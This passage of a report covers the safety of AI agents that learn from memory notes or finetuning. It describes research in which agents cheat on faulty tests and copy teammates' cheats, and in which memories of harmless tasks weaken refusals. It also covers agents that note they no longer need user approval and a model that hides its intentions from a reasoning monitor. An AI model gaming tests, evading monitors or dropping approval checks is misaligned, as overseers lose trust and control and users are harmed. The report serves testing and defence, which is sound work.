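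| Delete one person's data | Delete the entries and every copy | Train again without the data, or delete an adapter that serves only that person |
| Retest after a change | Test every separate memory | Run one test for everyone who uses the same weights |

Retesting is easier when agents learn through trained weights than through notes. At the GLM 5.3 prices given earlier, running 500 test tasks costs about $110 without notes and $190 with 20,000 tokens of notes. An owner with 100 customers, each with separate notes, would pay $19,000 to test every agent once, and each agent would differ from the tested version as soon as it saved another note. If the customers share one adapter, one $110 test covers them all, provided the adapter costs no more to serve than the original model. An owner can also release notes to everyone in tested batches, but then an agent can't use a new lesson until its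 batch is released.

If a reviewer asks the owner to erase her data, deleting one note isn't enough, because her name may also be in the raw trajectory, a summary and a backup. Ding and colleagues use the term "deletion propagation" for the requirement that a deletion reach such derived records. If the owner trained an adapter on the trajectory, erasing the text doesn't change the adapter. The owner has to return to a version from before that training run and retrain without her data, which would cost another $5,400 in the earlier GLM 5.3 example. Separate adapters for each customer limit the problem, because the owner can delete one without affecting the others.

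Retraining alone may not be enough either. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* that a model trained to drop a toxic behaviour can relapse if it keeps reading old transcripts that contain it.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a record for each adapter of what it is for, where it came from, when it is active and how to roll it back, before relying on it for recovery.

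### Whether readable means understood

Few people will read a large memory, even though the usual argument for keeping lessons as text is that a person can read them. The history that worked best for Mirtaheri and colleagues could hold 75,776 tokens, roughly 57,000 words, which would take about four hours to read.

Reading every entry may not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues simulated online discussions in which the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive. Later agents had neutral instructions and read a running summary of the discussion. Every summary scored below a toxicity filter's threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet with GPT-4o mini, the average toxicity of replies was 0.141 after summaries of hostile discussions and 0.001 after the others. The summaries of hostile discussions left out the insults but still described the discussion as a confrontation.

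In that test, the later agents could also see the message they were replying to. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, so the summary accounted for most of the effect. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 0.015 in a similar test with the message visible.

Rewriting toxic summaries left a gap of 0.086, while removing toxic messages before the model summarized them reduced the gap to 0.0004. Part of the improvement came from the second method also cleaning the messages that the next agent read. Still, an owner who wants to keep something out of memory should remove it from the trajectory before a model writes the lesson.

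### Harmless memories that weaken refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested whether ordinary experience weakens this training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software bugs for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the saved strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

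Adding an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%. Deleting the strategies would restore the original refusal rate, since the weights hadn't changed, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned from them about fixing bugs.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with seven models, using only memories from harmless tasks. Every model became less safe on all three sets of harmful tasks. The researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, to check whether a longer context was to blame. The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful browser tasks with lessons stored by ReasoningBank.

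| Model | Before learning | With memories of harmless tasks | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The memories themselves therefore caused the loss. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a safe response had become unsafe and found that most of the memories involved described how to carry out a task. An agent can learn from such entries how to proceed but not when to stop. GPT-4o became less safe when it retrieved more of them. Each entry was harmless on its own, so an overseer who approved them one at a time would have missed the problem.

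Saving examples of refusals to memory reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests. An owner who does this therefore has to test for both harm and unnecessary refusals.

### Learning the wrong lesson from good ratings

An agent can also learn from its memory to repeat actions that earned good ratings but harm the user or the business. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. Leading models chose the best-rated past action, despite the harm, in more than 60% of cases. They never did so without the history. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so the 60% doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

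A simulated customer service agent developed the same failure on its own. Over 100 rounds, its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had started to associate refunds with high ratings. The researchers asked it only ten test questions, once every ten rounds, so the size of the drop in safety is uncertain. But the result shows that an agent that passed its last test can become unsafe after learning one bad lesson.

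Ordinary conversation can loosen an agent's limits even without ratings. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that keeps memory files, in 24-turn conversations with simulated users about everyday tasks. If a user approves one action without checking it, the agent may save a note that it no longer needs to ask for approval.

The researchers scored each changed file from 0 to 3 on three risks: acting without permission, using more powerful tools, and skipping safety checks. They averaged the three scores, multiplied the average by a weight of up to 3 for the file's importance, and added up the results. With GPT-5.4, routine conversations scored 5.47 on average. Conversations with a planted malicious instruction scored at most 5.96, so most of the measured risk arose without an attacker. The score covers only what the agent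 wrote down, so it doesn't measure the agent's later actions.

StateGuard, a defence from Xu and colleagues, has other models inspect each change to the memory files and roll back the risky ones. With three models voting, the risk score fell below 0.15 for every agent, at less than half a cent per conversation. StateGuard missed about 5% of risky changes, but it flagged 49% to 61% of the harmless ones. If the software deleted every flagged change, the database agent could lose half its correct notes. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm flagged changes instead.

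### When several users share one memory

When users share an agent's memory, what it learns from one user can help others, but it can also be wrong for them. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user tells it that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent saves the exchange. A later user who means the previous calendar year then gets the wrong count.

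The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with up to three later questions that the agent, based on GPT-4o, could answer correctly without them. With the conventions in memory, the agent failed on between 57% and 71% of the later questions across two hospital databases and a simulated workplace chat. The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors in related questions, so a typical shared memory would cause fewer failures. On one of the databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so users had little sign that anything was wrong.

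Yang and colleagues then had a model remove each user's personal conventions before saving an exchange. In the workplace chat, the share of spoiled answers fell from 57% to 6%. In the hospital databases, it fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%, because the model cleaned the text but not the saved code. For example, a saved query can still round costs after the text explaining that rule is gone. The earlier advice to store runnable programs for repeated tasks therefore has a drawback, since the code needs its own review before other users share it.

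Sharing can also reveal private information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one member's preferred experimental methods in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent may summarize the playbook and reveal unpublished research.

Owners can prevent the most direct leaks with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the language model's judgement. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests with simulated users in which three measures each stopped an agent from retrieving another user's entries: separate stores, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval.

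### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

An agent's memory can pass on bad behavior as well as false information. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to write code to fit the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

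Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submitted code, which the software marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

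Vaid also tested whether the behaviour carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the habit carried over mainly through the full conversation. Keeping whole successful attempts in context, the method that worked best for Mirtaheri and colleagues, is therefore risky, because any cheat the grader accepts will be stored as a success.

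The effect depended on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

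An honest teammate's warning about a cheat worked best when it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted or rejected the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted.

### Safety loss from finetuning

The agents in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, as did those whose memories weakened their refusals. Shao and colleagues also studied agents that trained their own weights. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model writes coding problems for itself and learns from solving them. All the models the researchers tested, which had 7 or 14 billion parameters, gave fewer safe responses to standard sets of harmful requests after training. In two of the smaller models, tested every ten steps during a 200-step run, safety declined gradually throughout.

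The training problems contained nothing openly harmful, so filtering out dangerous examples would not have prevented the drop in safety. Extra safety training then raised one 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Some of these models were not very safe to begin with, because they started as base models, which have not yet been trained to be careful assistants. Stronger evidence comes from a computer-use agent that practised on tasks chosen from its recent failures. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the phishing links. A 70-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions also became less safe after training on planning tasks it had generated.

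Other work from 2024 and 2025 found effects well beyond the trained task. Shao and colleagues cite a study in which finetuning a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated areas. Vaid cites several studies in which cheating learned in training spread to other tasks. In another study Vaid cites, researchers trained a model with a reward that depended partly on a monitor of its written reasoning. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed its intentions. Owners should therefore avoid training an agent to satisfy the monitor they use to oversee it.

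This evidence doesn't show that finetuning is more dangerous than memory. Shao and colleagues used different models and tests for each, and the largest drop in refusals they measured from experience, 45 percentage points, came from memory.

### Whether agents will keep learning in text

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that long contexts, short notes and searchable documentation can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Suppose an agent has a million-token context, needs half of it for each task, and does ten tasks a day, saving 1,000 tokens of notes from each. The notes would take 50 days to fill the other half. By then, the developer may have released a better model that can inherit the notes and shorten them.

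The post also proposes training models to write better notes by rewarding them for how well a later copy performs and penalizing length. It acknowledges that this could make the notes dense and hard to read, which is a drawback for an overseer. A memory inherited by a new model also needs to be tested again, since that model may act differently on the same notes.

One reply agreed that notes might be enough for very capable AI, but called this a reason to prepare for rapid progress. It also argued that some learning in the weights would be easier than the post suggests, and that this adds to the danger. Another reply recommended publishing documentation so that future models learn it in their initial training. Every later model could then use the notes, but their writer could no longer withdraw them.

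Agents that keep what they learn as text may also perform worse than agents that train their weights. If so, owners will have a reason to use weight-trained agents even though they are harder to inspect. With either method, developers cannot do all their testing before release, because nobody can recreate in advance the months of experience that each agent will collect.

### A working procedure

The following procedure covers both routes, and the owner of one database agent could run most of it with ordinary software.

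1. Limit who can write. The agent saves notes only to the current customer's store. It can propose changes to shared notes, its standing instructions or its permissions, but a person has to approve them. If several agents share a record, the software should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends.
2. Clean the trajectory before a model summarizes it. This means removing personal data, hostile text and one user's private conventions, including any that are built into saved code.
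3. Log every change with its source. For a note, the log holds the old and new text, the trajectory, the user, the date, the model and the tasks to which the note applies. For an adapter, it holds the base model, the previous adapter, the training attempts and the test scores.
4. Run a fixed set of test tasks after every training run, every change of model and every batch of new notes. The set should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound risky, tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and ordinary work. It should also count how often the agent checks its results, since agents with past attempts in context tend to skip checks.
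5. Save the notes, adapter, model version and software settings together as one version. Restoring an old adapter with newer notes creates a combination that nobody has tested.
6. If a test fails, restore the last version that passed, then add later changes back in small groups to find the cause. Repeat any deletions that people requested since that version, or the rollback will bring their data back. Actions outside the system, such as refunds, need separate correction.

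The agent must not be able to see or change the tests or the pass mark. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that a benchmark can miss drift even when it records every update, because the standard for accepting updates may have changed too. The owner should also run the tests with the agent's memory empty. If the agent fails with its notes but passes without them, the notes are probably the cause. If it fails both times, the owner should look first at the adapter or the model.

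The test set has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If an agent gives an unsafe response to 1% of harmful requests, a test with 100 such requests has a 37% chance of finding no unsafe responses. With 300 requests, that chance falls to about 5%. A small test set can catch a collapse like the one in the refund experiment, but it may miss the start of a slow decline.
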